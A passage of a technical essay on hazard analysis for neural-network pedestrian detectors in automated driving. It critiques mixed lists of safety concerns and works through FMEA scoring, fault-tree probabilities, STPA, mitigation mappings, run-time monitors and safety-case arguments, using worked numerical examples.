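Sämann and colleagues avoid much of this mixing by listing only five things that the network lacks, such as robustness and explainability. They put causes before the list, under two headings. "Inherited reasons" are the principles on which current AI works, which they accept as given. "Acquired reasons" arise during development, from the specification of the ODD and the data to the architecture, training and output processing. Errors come after the list and include missed objects, bounding boxes of the wrong size and answers that take too long. An unbalanced data set is therefore classed as an acquired reason and kept separate from robustness.

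Two of these five missing properties reappear under other names among the fourteen "sources" on Abrecht and colleagues' list, since brittleness is a lack of robustness and incomprehensibility is a lack of explainability. They therefore overstate the contrast between the missing properties and their own sources. They add that their categories show that concerns also come from the open world and from the difficulties of analysis and evaluation. This point is fair, since none of the five missing properties covers a flawed test.

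Even the five are not quite uniform. Sämann and colleagues describe an insufficiency as something that certain data trigger, but no image triggers a lack of explainability. Overconfidence also appears twice, as an example of implausible output and as a type of error.

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) chose these five over several alternatives and note that the field still has no common taxonomy. They report that one alternative, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, has six properties for camera perception, including domain shift, robustness and confidence. Another, ISO/PAS 8800, puts bias in the same group of properties as fairness. Pavlitska and colleagues aim to assess the risk that each limitation poses, yet they keep lack of explainability on their list while describing it as "not directly hazardous".

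## What mixed entries do to hazard analysis

In a hazard analysis, engineers work out before release how a car could cause harm, how likely this is and how serious it would be. Under ISO 21448, they should examine the system's architecture for functional insufficiencies, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, object that the standard gives no concrete method for doing so and no detailed guidance on rating severity. To fill this gap, a team could copy the fourteen entries of a published list of concerns into a worksheet and rate each one. But the usual worksheet has separate columns for causes, failures and consequences, and the list has only one column.

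### One score for each column

The best-known worksheet of this kind comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in seven steps. Engineers list a component's functions and the ways each can go wrong, called failure modes. For each failure mode, they note the effect, the cause and the controls that might reveal it. They then score the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the chance of detection, each from 1 to 10. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number and deal with the highest numbers first.

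The detection score has to be high when a failure is hard to detect. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale in reverse, which would rank the failures that tests catch most easily highest. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) avoids the confusion by scoring the "lack of detectability".

One failure mode of the pedestrian detector is that it draws no box around a person in dark clothing at dusk. The effect is that the car doesn't brake, and the team might score its severity at 10. The cause is a shortage of dusk images in training, which the team scores at 5 for occurrence. The test set also contains few dusk scenes, so the team scores detection at 6, and the risk priority number is 300.

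If the team starts instead from Abrecht and colleagues' list, the shortage of images comes under insufficient coverage, the weakness at dusk under brittleness, and the missing tests under unknown predictions for rare cases. Each entry belongs in a different column, but the team has to give each one all three scores. If it has the man in the dark coat in mind each time, it will write 300 three times, and one problem will take the first three places in the ranking. If it has other cases in mind, the scores change. Brittleness might get a severity of 10 for a missed pedestrian or 5 for needless braking at a poster, and the entry doesn't specify which case to score.

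Whether something is a cause, a failure mode or an effect also depends on the part of the system that the engineers are analysing. IEC 60812, the international standard for FMEA, describes how the effect of a failure at one level can become the failure mode at the next level up. In the example, it looks like this:

| Level of analysis | Cause | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Recording drivers stop work at five | Few dusk images in the training set | Detector often misses people at dusk |
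| Detector | Few dusk images in the training set | Detector often misses people at dusk | Braking function gives no command |
| Braking function | Detector often misses people at dusk | Braking function gives no command | Car drives on towards the person |

The shortage of dusk images comes before the weakness, and the weakness before the missing command, at every level of analysis. Sorting entries is therefore not arbitrary, even though an entry's role can change with the level. A team can choose any level as long as it keeps to it for the whole worksheet. A list that puts data gaps, weaknesses and untested scenes in the same column changes level from row to row.

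*Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025), by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues at the self-driving vehicle developer Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, keeps all its failure modes at one level. It analyses the development process instead of the network. Its worksheet divides development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and each failure mode is a way of carrying out a step badly. For example, data requests can be incomplete or arrive so late that the seasons have changed. In this analysis, the shortage of dusk images is the effect of a poor request, and a weak detector is a later consequence.

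The drawback is that the rows list failures far removed from any accident. It is hard to score the severity of an incomplete data request without knowing what the network is for. Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The ML FMEA in Action*, report that the traditional scoring criteria were ambiguous for machine-learning development, and they supply new ones. They also add a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses hazards for the whole system, and they give label production its own step, which it lacked among the first eleven. They describe the method as proven, but they developed it themselves.

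### Burton's rows

Burton adapts FMEA to the trained network. His causal model resembles the chain in ISO 21448 but starts one step earlier, with limitations in the training data or the architecture. An error in the network's output becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing, such as a plausibility check, doesn't compensate for it. In his example, the car must detect each pedestrian within the critical range at least once in any sequence of *N* images, accurately enough to avoid a collision. A missing bounding box is therefore an error, which becomes a failure if the same pedestrian's box is missing from *N* images in a row.

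His worksheet has separate columns for the type of error, the insufficiency and the cause, followed by measures for development and operation. Four of its rows, slightly reworded, are:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure in development | Measure in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Lack of generalisation | Underspecification, scalable oversight | Balanced training set | None |
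| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence | Uncalibrated softmax values | Temperature scaling | None |
| Missed person | Lack of robustness | Response of DNNs to minor changes in the input | Adversarial training | Robustness certificates |
| False alarm | Lack of generalisation | Shift | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

The first row works well because it separates the cause from the insufficiency. "Scalable oversight" is the problem of supervising a system when checking every case would take too much time or money, and underspecification means the requirements leave too much open. Engineers can examine both without running the detector, then test it for a lack of generalisation.

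The second row lists the same fact as both cause and effect. Softmax is the function that turns a network's raw scores into confidence values, so the row amounts to the claim that confidence values are unreliable because they are unreliable. The training choices that Guo and colleagues varied, such as network depth and weight decay, would be better entries for the cause. The robustness row has the same defect.

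The last row shows why the separation is worth the effort. Lack of generalisation appears with two different causes, which call for different measures. With a single "concern" column, the worksheet would have one row for lack of generalisation, and the team could easily stop after balancing the training set. However, Burton's "none" under development is right only for shifts like the arrival of electric scooters, and is too pessimistic for longer nights.

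The medical study sorts the causes of a faulty prediction into "hardware failure", "unstable model" and "improper input". Engineers can count hardware failures and improper inputs because they happen at particular times, but instability is a constant property of the model. Its frequency can only mean how often the model gives a wrong answer, which depends on the inputs, and inputs already have their own category.

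### Entries that take no rating

The network's incomprehensibility is even harder to score. It is always present, so its occurrence would be 10. Everyone on the team knows about it, so its detection score would be 1. Its severity has no sensible value, because no journey ends differently just because nobody can explain the network. If the team enters a 10 because people could die, the risk priority number is 100, a third of the figure for the weakness at dusk. This number is meaningless, because the lack of understanding affects every row in the worksheet.

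A lack of interpretability should be counted in the detection scores of the other rows. If the engineers had a reliable tool showing that the detector depends on the contrast between a coat and the background, they would probably discover the weakness at dusk before release. The detection score for that row might then fall from 6 to 3, and its risk priority number from 300 to 150.

Burton's worksheet has no row for a lack of explainability either, because he counts it among his exacerbating factors. He accepts explanation methods such as heat maps as evidence, but warns that they may not directly measure anything that leads to errors. They can increase confidence in other analyses. Leaving interpretability out altogether is simpler but will probably make the detection scores too optimistic.

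Other defects in the evidence distort the scores but should not be listed as separate rows. Data leakage and faulty test labels make errors look rarer than they are, so the team scores occurrence too low in the rows that rely on the test. Adding a row for "labelling quality" would not correct those scores, so the engineers have to revise the affected rows.

A team can rate distributional shift only together with the weakness it exposes, and can rate unreliable confidence only together with the function that uses the confidence scores. Neither entry has a severity that the team could look up and reuse in its next project.

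### Counting one shift twice

Engineers who want probabilities instead of scores often use a fault tree, in which gates connect the unwanted event at the top to the basic events that can cause it. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means one is enough. If the events are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate they usually add them, which is nearly exact for rare independent events.

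*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) shows how a network can fit into such a tree. Its example is an emergency braking system that has to recognise a particular sign. One basic event covers random hardware failures, and another covers insufficient performance of the network, which can either falsely confirm a sign or fail to confirm one. These two errors are mutually exclusive, so the probability of insufficient performance is exactly the sum of their probabilities.

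The entries in a list of concerns aren't mutually exclusive, and one often causes another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a probability of 0.01 that a new kind of vehicle spreads through the city within a year. If it does, the training data may no longer cover the street well enough and the confidence scores may become unreliable, each with a probability of 0.8. Neither problem arises without the new vehicle, and the two are independent once it has spread. Each problem therefore has an overall probability of 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008.

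If the radar check can make up for poor coverage as long as the scores are reliable, the car fails only when both problems occur. A team that treats the two entries as independent calculates 0.008 × 0.008 = 0.000064, but the correct figure is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0064, a hundred times higher. If either problem is enough to cause a failure, the team adds 0.008 and 0.008 to get 0.016, but the correct figure is 0.01 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.0096.

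| When the car fails | Entries treated as separate events | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only if both problems occur | 0.000064 | 0.0064 |
| If either problem occurs | 0.016 | 0.0096 |

The first mistake makes a backup look a hundred times better than it is, while the second only makes the car look more dangerous than it is. The error from adding grows if the team also includes the entry for distributional shift. The sum becomes 0.01 + 0.008 + 0.008 = 0.026, almost three times the correct figure, although there was only one event.

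The factor of one hundred holds only if the problems never arise without the shift. If each also had a probability of 0.05 in a year without the new vehicle, its overall probability would be 0.0575. Multiplying these probabilities would give 0.0033 instead of the correct 0.0089, an error of less than a factor of three. The error is largest when the problems are otherwise rare, which is what a careful team tries to achieve.

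Fault trees can handle the example correctly if the engineers draw them differently. Let S be the shift, A the loss of coverage once the shift has happened, and B the loss of reliable confidence. If the engineers put S under both branches, the top event becomes (S and A) and (S and B). This is equivalent to S and A and B, so S counts once and the probability is 0.0064. But they need to know that the shift is a cause of the other two, and a list that gives all three the same rank leaves that out. Gansch et al. (2025) combine fault trees with causal Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each event has a probability that depends on its direct causes, and try out the approach on a perception system for automated driving. Their approach lets analysts use both measured data and expert judgement about what causes what.

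The same mistake can occur within a single entry. Suppose the detector misses 3% of pedestrians in each frame, and the car fails if it misses someone in ten frames in a row. If the misses were independent, that would practically never happen. But suppose 2% of pedestrians wear dark clothes that make the detector miss them in 90% of frames. Because their clothes stay the same from frame to frame, about 0.7% of all pedestrians (0.02 × 0.9¹⁰) will go undetected for ten frames. Burton makes the general point that later processing may filter out scattered errors, whereas consecutive ones can be harder to detect.

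*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses fault trees to divide a safety target for the whole system into requirements for its parts, and doesn't put concerns into the tree. For a classifier, it estimates the probability of misclassifying a random input. The estimate depends on how often each kind of input occurs in use, known as the operational profile, and on how robust the network is around such inputs. A shift in the inputs changes the operational profile, so engineers account for it by recalculating that probability.

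### Starting from the wrong output

If the entries are hard to rate, a team might ignore them and start from the detector's possible wrong outputs, which are much easier to list. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) applies FMEA in this way and ranks misclassifications by risk. Misreading a 60 km/h limit as 120 km/h ranks as dangerous because it could make the car speed.

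Abrecht and colleagues argue that dealing with wrong outputs directly, if possible at all, "will not be sufficient". Their example of two stop signs, one with an adversarial patch and one missing from the training data, supports this. The output insufficiency can be the same in both cases, but training against attacks would do little for the unfamiliar sign, and adding photographs of that sign to the training data might do little against the patch. An analyst who enters only "stop sign missed" can't tell which remedy to choose. Nor can they estimate how often the miss will happen, because that depends on attackers in the first case and on where the team recorded its data in the second.

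Their argument doesn't apply to every measure, though. They mention sensor fusion themselves as a mitigation that helps with several underlying issues. If a map also records the junction, the car can stop at a missed sign regardless of why the network missed it. The analyst still needs to know the source of the error to check that the backup doesn't fail for the same reason. Severity is best rated from the output, because the harm depends on what the car does next and not on why the network was wrong. A workable analysis therefore takes severity from the output and likelihood from the source, which is what the separate columns are for.

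A hazard analysis that lists only wrong outputs, such as detection errors, also misses hazards in which the output is right. Gupta (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)*, summarises a framework by Colin Smith, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai that includes such cases. In one example, some lane markings have disappeared, so the network follows other markings. It measures the distance to them accurately but keeps the car in the wrong lane.

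### System-theoretic analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) covers cases like the wrong lane because analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, not with failures. They draw the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller gives commands and receives feedback. For each command, they consider four ways it can be unsafe. For example, the braking function might not brake when it should, brake when it shouldn't, brake too late, or stop braking too soon. After that, they look for reasons, such as a detector that reports an empty road.

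Entries from a mixed list cause fewer problems here because analysts use them as prompts for possible reasons and don't have to assign them likelihoods. Evidence defects also fit if analysts draw the development process as a control loop too, with the engineers as the controller, their decisions to retrain or release as the commands, and test results as the feedback. Leakage then makes the feedback false, while incomprehensibility leaves a gap in it.

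Few STPA analyses cover development as well as operation. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, and only two modelled both. *UniSTPA* (2025) reports that existing studies in automated driving mostly cover individual modules of conventional systems, so they offer little for analysing a network that does the whole driving task.

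Qi and colleagues therefore developed an extension, DeepSTPA, which also covers development and the layers inside the network. They tried it on an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system receives rewards for good decisions in a simulator. The unsafe control actions they list include a developer writing an incomplete reward function and the network failing to send the right signal. The extension adds causes that the operational loop leaves out, but it doesn't by itself separate causes from symptoms. For example, they list both the network's inadequate generalisation and a sparse reward signal as reasons for wrong value estimates. Inadequate generalisation restates the weakness, while the reward signal is something developers can change.

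The DeepSTPA paper compares its method with an earlier STPA of a braking system. It rates DeepSTPA "comprehensive" and the earlier analysis "partial" at identifying hazards and causes, and rates DeepSTPA higher in cost and difficulty. These ratings are self-assessed, with no count of hazards found and no second team to repeat the analysis. A method that models more steps will also produce more entries.

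### What practitioners made of the methods

In 2022, Rismani and colleagues asked 30 machine-learning practitioners from six companies what they thought of both methods, in interviews that mostly lasted about an hour. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method with an example from another field, a car tyre for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA. Participants then discussed for ten minutes how they would apply that method to a system they had assessed before. The interviews concerned social and ethical risks such as discrimination, and the participants had no expertise in safety engineering, so the results apply to car perception only by analogy.

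Most of the practitioners liked the structure, and several found the ordered steps of FMEA useful. They easily named failure modes but doubted they could name all of them. One researcher said it would be hard to divide a model into functions, because its features spread through the network and "the boundaries are not there anymore". Practitioners suggested analysing the intended uses of a product or the steps of its development instead, and Schmitt and colleagues later chose the development steps.

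Likelihood was also hard to estimate, and one participant could not say whether a future harm was "10% likely, 90% likely". Participants also found that colleagues from different fields began at different ends of the chain. A product manager said that sociologists come "from the harm perspective" while engineers think in terms of failure. A team like that would probably list both harms and failures in a single column for concerns.

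Rismani and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which Martelaro and others interviewed eight participants and concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning, and that teams lacked the incentives and underestimated the work. Both studies collected opinions. The most direct test of whether the mixture matters in practice would be to give one team a mixed list and another a sorted one and compare how many hazards each finds, but neither study did this.

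## What mixed entries do to the assignment of mitigations

Once a team has worked out how the car could cause harm, it has to choose measures and decide which problem each one deals with. Willers and colleagues provide a table that matches their nine concerns with ten mitigations. Engineers can read it as a network of 24 links, each joining one concern to one mitigation. Sorted by mitigation, the links are:

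| Mitigation | Concerns it serves | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable confidence output | Data distribution, shift over time, rare situations, unreliable confidence, brittleness | 5 |
| Testing | Data distribution, rare situations, unreliable confidence, brittleness | 4 |
| Deep analysis of test results | Data distribution, rare situations, brittleness | 3 |
| Continuous learning and updating | Shift over time, rare situations, brittleness | 3 |
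| Justified data acquisition strategy | Data distribution, rare situations | 2 |
| Labelling guidelines | Data distribution, labelling quality | 2 |
| Grey-box methods, such as heat maps | Incomprehensible behaviour, unreliable confidence | 2 |
| Adversarial threat models and defences | Brittleness | 1 |
| Data partitioning guidelines | Separation of test and training data | 1 |
| Evaluation with respect to safety | Metrics | 1 |

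The number of mitigations linked to a concern is a poor measure of how well a team has it under control. Data distribution, rare situations and brittleness have five mitigations each, while incomprehensible behaviour, separation of test data, labelling quality and metrics have only one each. A project manager might take these four for the weak points of the safety case. All four are at least partly evidence defects, however, and a single measure can greatly reduce some of them. For example, recording test images on different days and in different places from the training images removes most of the leakage. Brittleness probably has five mitigations because none of them comes close to solving it.

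Three of the links are also hard to explain. The table links testing to unreliable confidence, the analysis of test results to data distribution, and updating to brittleness, but the description of each mitigation does not name that concern among those it helps with.

### A problem and its own remedy

The fifth concern is "unreliable confidence information", and the first mitigation against it is "enabling the output of reliable confidence information". This name states the goal of the mitigation but not the method. The methods are in the description and include recalibration and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network on the same image several times with randomly chosen parts switched off and treats the spread of the results as uncertainty.

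The wording would be harmless if the mitigation served only this concern, but the table also uses reliable confidence against data gaps, shift, rare situations and brittleness. Those four uses are possible only if the confidence has first been made reliable, which is the purpose of the link to this concern. Yet the table shows all five links in the same way.

Other mitigations also rely on confidence scores, although the table doesn't show the link. Willers and colleagues want engineers analysing test results to examine cases with high uncertainty as well as wrong predictions. Their safety-oriented evaluation could accept a missed object if a low confidence value warns the rest of the car. For updating, "a DNN or some other mechanism" has to recognise new and useful data in the field and send it to a data centre for retraining. Shift over time has only two mitigations, reliable confidence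 and updating, so both may depend on a network detecting that an input is unfamiliar.

### What each causal role allows engineers to do

An entry's causal role limits what engineers can do about it and determines how they can tell whether a measure worked.

| Causal role | What engineers can do | Example for the pedestrian detector | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Remove it, or track it if they can't | Record images at dusk; count how many night scenes the cars meet | The retrained network misses fewer people; the count gives a warning before misses pile up |
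| Standing weakness | Reduce it | Train on noisy and blurred images | The miss rate on damaged images falls |
| Symptom | Catch it at run time | Let the tracking software bridge a few missing boxes | The software catches many misses and raises few false alarms |
| Missing property | Build it in | Recalibrate the confidence scores | About 90% of boxes with a score of 0.9 contain a person |
| Evidence defect | Correct it | Remove near-duplicates of training images from the test set | The test result becomes more accurate, though the network is the same |

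Burton similarly distinguishes design-time measures, which suppress causes, from operation-time measures, which stop the remaining errors from becoming failures. He wants engineers to argue separately for each class of insufficiency or error that an operation-time measure is effective. He quantifies effectiveness as diagnostic coverage, the proportion of errors in a class that the measure detects.

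A monitor's overall coverage can be misleading when the detector's misses have different causes. Suppose the detector misses 100 pedestrians in a test, 60 because something briefly hid them and 40 because they wore dark clothes at dusk. A monitor catches 48 of the first group (80%) and 2 of the second (5%), so its overall coverage is 50%. A team that records 50% for both problems will overestimate the monitor's coverage of people in dark clothes at dusk by a factor of ten.

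### Credit for the wrong job

The table lists testing as a mitigation for brittleness. The detector finds 95 of 100 people in clean images and 88 after ordinary noise, blur and rain. Even a thorough robustness test only measures this drop. If the engineers then retrain the detector on damaged images and it finds 92, the improvement comes from the retraining. In a safety case, crediting both testing and retraining with reducing brittleness would count the same four extra detections twice.

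Testing can also lower the risk by keeping bad detectors off the road. Suppose one in five candidate detectors has a serious weakness in rain, the test exposes nine in ten of these, and the team rejects every detector that fails. Out of 100 candidates, 80 sound ones and 2 weak ones pass, so the probability that the released detector has the weakness falls from 20% to 2.4%. Testing has not made any network less brittle, and the benefit disappears if the team releases a detector that failed. The reduction comes from the release decision, so the safety case has to show that the team would have rejected a detector that failed.

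Listing reliable confidence as a mitigation for gaps in the data gives it similarly undeserved credit. Recalibration adds no dusk images, so the gap remains. In a safety case, recalibration is at most evidence that the car handles uncertain bounding boxes better.

Such mistakes can stay hidden until someone changes another part of the car. If a safety case lists the tracking software as reducing the detector's brittleness, a team that reuses the detector with simpler tracking software will expect the detector to be more robust than it is.

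### Is overlap harmless?

Abrecht and colleagues concede that their fourteen concerns may partly overlap, but say this "is not an issue" because a mitigation for the overlap can address all the concerns involved. Their example is drift detection, which checks whether incoming data still resemble earlier data and can address both shift over time and domain mismatch.

This is right about the work. The team builds one drift detector instead of two, and two rows in a document can refer to it without harm.

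Overlap becomes a problem when engineers add up how much protection they have. If five branches of a safety case cite reliable confidence estimates, the five arguments look separate but all depend on one measure. Removing that measure from the mapping by Willers and colleagues leaves 19 of the 24 links between concerns and mitigations. The only mitigation left for distributional shift over time is then updating, which protects the cars only after engineers have collected new data, retrained the network and distributed it.

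The overlap argument is also hard to reconcile with Abrecht and colleagues' warning that a deep network's estimate of its own uncertainty has the same generalisation problems as its other predictions. The concerns that rely on this estimate for mitigation include shift, rare situations and brittleness, which all involve unfamiliar or disturbed inputs. The estimate is therefore likely to fail when it is needed for several concerns at once.

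As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 1% of the detector's boxes are wrong in clear weather and a confidence check catches 90% of these errors. In fog, 20% of the boxes are wrong and the check catches 10% of the errors. If one box in twenty comes from a foggy scene, then 10,000 boxes include 95 errors from clear weather and 100 from fog. The check catches about 86 of the first group and 10 of the second, or 49% of all errors. The overall rate is this low because the 5% of boxes from foggy scenes contain about half of the errors, and the check misses most of those.

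Attackers can exploit the same dependence. Willers and colleagues describe an extra network that detects adversarial attacks and note that attackers could target it too. A measure that uses a different source of information is less likely to fail for the same reason. In one row of his analysis, Burton pairs failures to detect people with a comparison against data from other sensors. Radar, for example, can detect the man in the dark coat when darkness hides him from a camera.

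### Monitors and networks on the same bad images

A run-time monitor is software that checks a network during operation and rejects inputs or outputs it classifies as unsafe. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested how well monitors work when image quality drops. The monitored network, a small YOLO detector, finds the runway in images from an aircraft about to land. They trained it on 6,410 artificial images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways, which they then degraded with fog, noise, extra brightness and two kinds of blur, at three levels of severity. An image counted as a failure if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it closely.

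They compared two monitors on the damaged images. The input monitor works without the network. It measures four properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects the image if any is extreme compared with the training images. The internal monitor reads numbers from the network's last layer before the output and rejects the image if they differ from those that accompany correct detections. The table converts the results into shares of the images the detector got wrong and of those it got right.

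| Test images | Detector wrong | Wrong images rejected by internal monitor | Right images rejected by internal monitor | Wrong images rejected by input monitor | Right images rejected by input monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20% | 20% | 8% | 20% | 19% |
| Strong fog | 29% | 27% | 13% | 96% | 94% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 18% | 16% | 22% |
| Strong brightness | 61% | 34% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
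| Strong defocus blur | 62% | 21% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 6% | 46% | 100% | 100% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would reject equal shares of the detector's failures and successes. The internal monitor does clearly better than that on undamaged images. Under strong noise it does much worse, rejecting nearly half of the images that the detector handles correctly but only 6% of the failures. Dario and colleagues explain its weakness on damaged images by its close connection to the network, which makes it sensitive to the same disturbances. Another, more specific reason is likely that the monitor examines the boxes that the detector draws, so if the detector fails to find the runway in the noise, there may be nothing to examine.

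The input monitor doesn't depend on the network. Under strong noise it catches every failure, but only because it rejects every image, so it can't separate safe images from unsafe ones. Even at the lowest noise level it rejected almost all images, although the detector was right on 68% of them. Under medium frosted blur it missed most failures, so independence from the network did not guarantee that it would detect the damage.

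Dario and colleagues recommend using several monitors in sequence, including a third that compares the aircraft's position and angle with the operational design domain. On undamaged images, the three together rejected 48% of the failures, not far below the sum of what each achieved alone. They also rejected 39% of the correct images, which brought the total to 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught 41% of the failures, so most of the combined gain comes from rejecting many images. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

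Artificial images of runways are very different from street scenes with pedestrians, and the team deliberately chose a simple input monitor. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that rejects photographs in which it predicts that YOLOv8 has missed a person. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. With three monitors based on the detector's internal features, it found only 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the photographs they accepted. With a fourth monitor, which compared those features with the output of DINO, a separately trained general-purpose vision network, the figure was 84.5%.

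This fits the idea that a monitor needs information from outside the network it monitors. But Zimmermann and colleagues also trained their monitor on labelled examples of the detector's failures, which the other three didn't have, so the outside network may not explain the whole advantage. The advantage was also smaller than the large margin the paper claims on unfamiliar images such as cartoons, sketches and bad-weather photographs, where recall among accepted images averaged 34.2%, against 29.8% to 32.8% for the other three.

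*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021) similarly reports that the performance of the monitors it tested depended almost linearly on the performance of the network they supervised.

Monitors can do better if they use what the network detected earlier. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes one that tracks objects over time and warns when a nearby pedestrian disappears from the detector's output without having left the monitored area. It warned in over 93% of the failure cases and gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, though with only 100 scenarios the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3.6%. This kind of check also misses any pedestrian the detector never found.

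### Measures that work against each other

Even an effective monitor can become less useful when engineers improve the network. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor that can trigger emergency action. Further training could make the car as a whole less safe even when it made the controller safer.

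For example, suppose the old controller makes 100 dangerous errors over some distance and the monitor catches 90, leaving 10. After training, the controller makes only 40 errors, but most of the errors that training removed were obvious ones. The monitor now catches 25, leaving 15. A team that assumed that training cuts errors by 60% and that the monitor still catches 90% would expect only 4 to remain.

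Adversarial training creates a trade-off within the network because it can make the network less accurate on ordinary images or less robust to some kinds of damage. Suppose the detector finds 95 of 100 people in ordinary scenes but only 5 of 100 when an attacker has put up an adversarial patch. After adversarial training, it finds 91 in ordinary scenes and 40 when there is a patch. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a patch, the original network misses about 501 people per 10,000 encounters and the retrained one misses about 901. The retrained network misses fewer people only if more than about 10% of encounters involve a patch.

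Counting encounters somewhat understates the value of adversarial training. A patch stays on its wall and can fool every car of the same model that drives past, so the harm would be concentrated in one place and might grow quickly. But engineers can also deal with patches without changing the network. Abrecht and colleagues mention sensor fusion as an alternative, and adding a second sensor that detects the missed person does not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. A list that marks brittleness as resolved after adversarial training omits both this alternative and the 400 additional misses.

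Burton treats safety assurance as an optimisation of conflicting properties. In his example, filters can often remove false alarms at run time, but there may be no effective run-time measure for missed people. During design, engineers can therefore train the network to miss fewer people and accept more false alarms. If this lowers the miss rate from 5% to 3% but raises the number of false boxes from 10 to 30 per thousand images, a filter that removes 80% of them leaves 6. Each measure makes sense only because of the other, so a team that assigned them to separate entries and judged them separately might reject the change in training.

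Some conflicts between mitigations affect the test evidence. The analysis of test results is supposed to show engineers what to improve, but repeated use of a test set is a form of leakage. Willers and colleagues ask in a footnote that the final test set remain unseen until the end. Their table doesn't link the analysis of test results to the separation of test and training data, although the analysis can undo the separation.

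### Who owns an entry

Grouping concerns by origin, as Abrecht and colleagues do, assigns a mitigation to the right team when that team can do everything necessary. For example, a data engineer can keep duplicate frames out of the test set without involving anyone else.

Labelling quality also belongs to the data group, but having one owner can be a disadvantage. If the same people draw the bounding boxes for the training and test data from the same instructions, they will overlook pedestrians behind parked cars in both sets, and the test will not reveal the resulting errors. It would be safer for the test engineers to write their own instructions and commission their own labels, at least for a sample, so that the entry has two owners who check each other.

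Brittleness can go unmitigated when two teams each rely on the other's work. Suppose the machine-learning engineers know that the detector sometimes loses a person for five frames, but don't fix this because the tracking software bridges gaps of up to five frames. Later, the tracking team hears that the detector has improved and reduces the limit to three, because old boxes had been staying on the road for too long. Both teams can report that they have mitigated brittleness, but the car now sometimes loses a person for two frames, which neither team expected.

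It is hard to find an owner for shift over time. The engineers who trained the network may be working on another car when electric scooters appear, and nobody in the company can prevent the scooters' arrival. Willers and colleagues ask for measures that remain effective over the product's lifetime, and ISO 21448 requires monitoring in the field. The owner therefore has to be a team that still has access to the cars' data years after release and has the authority to order an update. The overlap in the longer Bosch list helps here because domain mismatch can be assigned to the data engineers before release and shift over time to the team that looks after the fleet, even if both use the same drift detector.

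When an entry spans several roles, a company can assign each measure to the team able to carry it out and make one safety engineer responsible for the result. For the man in the dark coat, the data engineers record at dusk, the machine-learning engineers retrain the detector, the fusion team adds the radar, and the test engineers build a separate dusk test. The safety engineer is responsible for how often the whole car fails to brake for people at dusk, and has to find out why if that number doesn't fall after all four teams have finished.

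## What mixed entries do to the claim that all concerns are covered

When every entry has an owner and every owner reports success, the manufacturer can try to argue from the list to the safety of the detector. Written out, the argument is:

1. The list contains every relevant safety concern.
2. The engineers have shown that each concern on the list is absent or under control.
3. If each concern is under control, all their combinations are under control too.
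4. Therefore the detector is acceptably safe.

Engineers seldom write all of this down. The most detailed attempt to build a safety case in this way comes from safe.trAIn, a German project on driverless regional trains that, according to the research organisation Fraunhofer, ran from January 2022 to March 2025. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) write that to demonstrate the safety of the train's obstacle detector, "we need to show that all AI Safety Concerns are sufficiently mitigated". This makes mitigation a necessary condition for safety. For the argument above to hold, mitigation must also be sufficient, which requires that the list is complete and that the concerns don't combine in some harmful way.

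### Can a list be complete?

Zeller and Schnitzer adapted the earlier Siemens list of 24 "AI hazards" into 22 concerns for the train. They concede that nobody claims such lists are complete, and recommend adding entries whenever new concerns come up in a project. This is sensible advice, but the completeness of the list is still an assumption.

Engineers can check some lists of symptoms for completeness by logic alone. For each person within braking distance, a pedestrian detector either draws a box or doesn't, and any box it draws is accurate or inaccurate and arrives in time or too late. Together with boxes drawn where nobody is standing, these cases cover every way the boxes can be wrong. Lists of causes are harder to check because new causes keep appearing on the street, but a team can at least look for flaws in each step of development.

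Neither check works on a mixed list, because its entries aren't all parts of the same whole. Suppose a list contains unrepresentative data, label errors and brittleness. An auditor who asks what is missing doesn't know whether to look for more causes, weaknesses or flaws in the tests. The list also gets longer whenever someone adds a weakness whose cause is already there, so its length is a poor measure of how much it covers.

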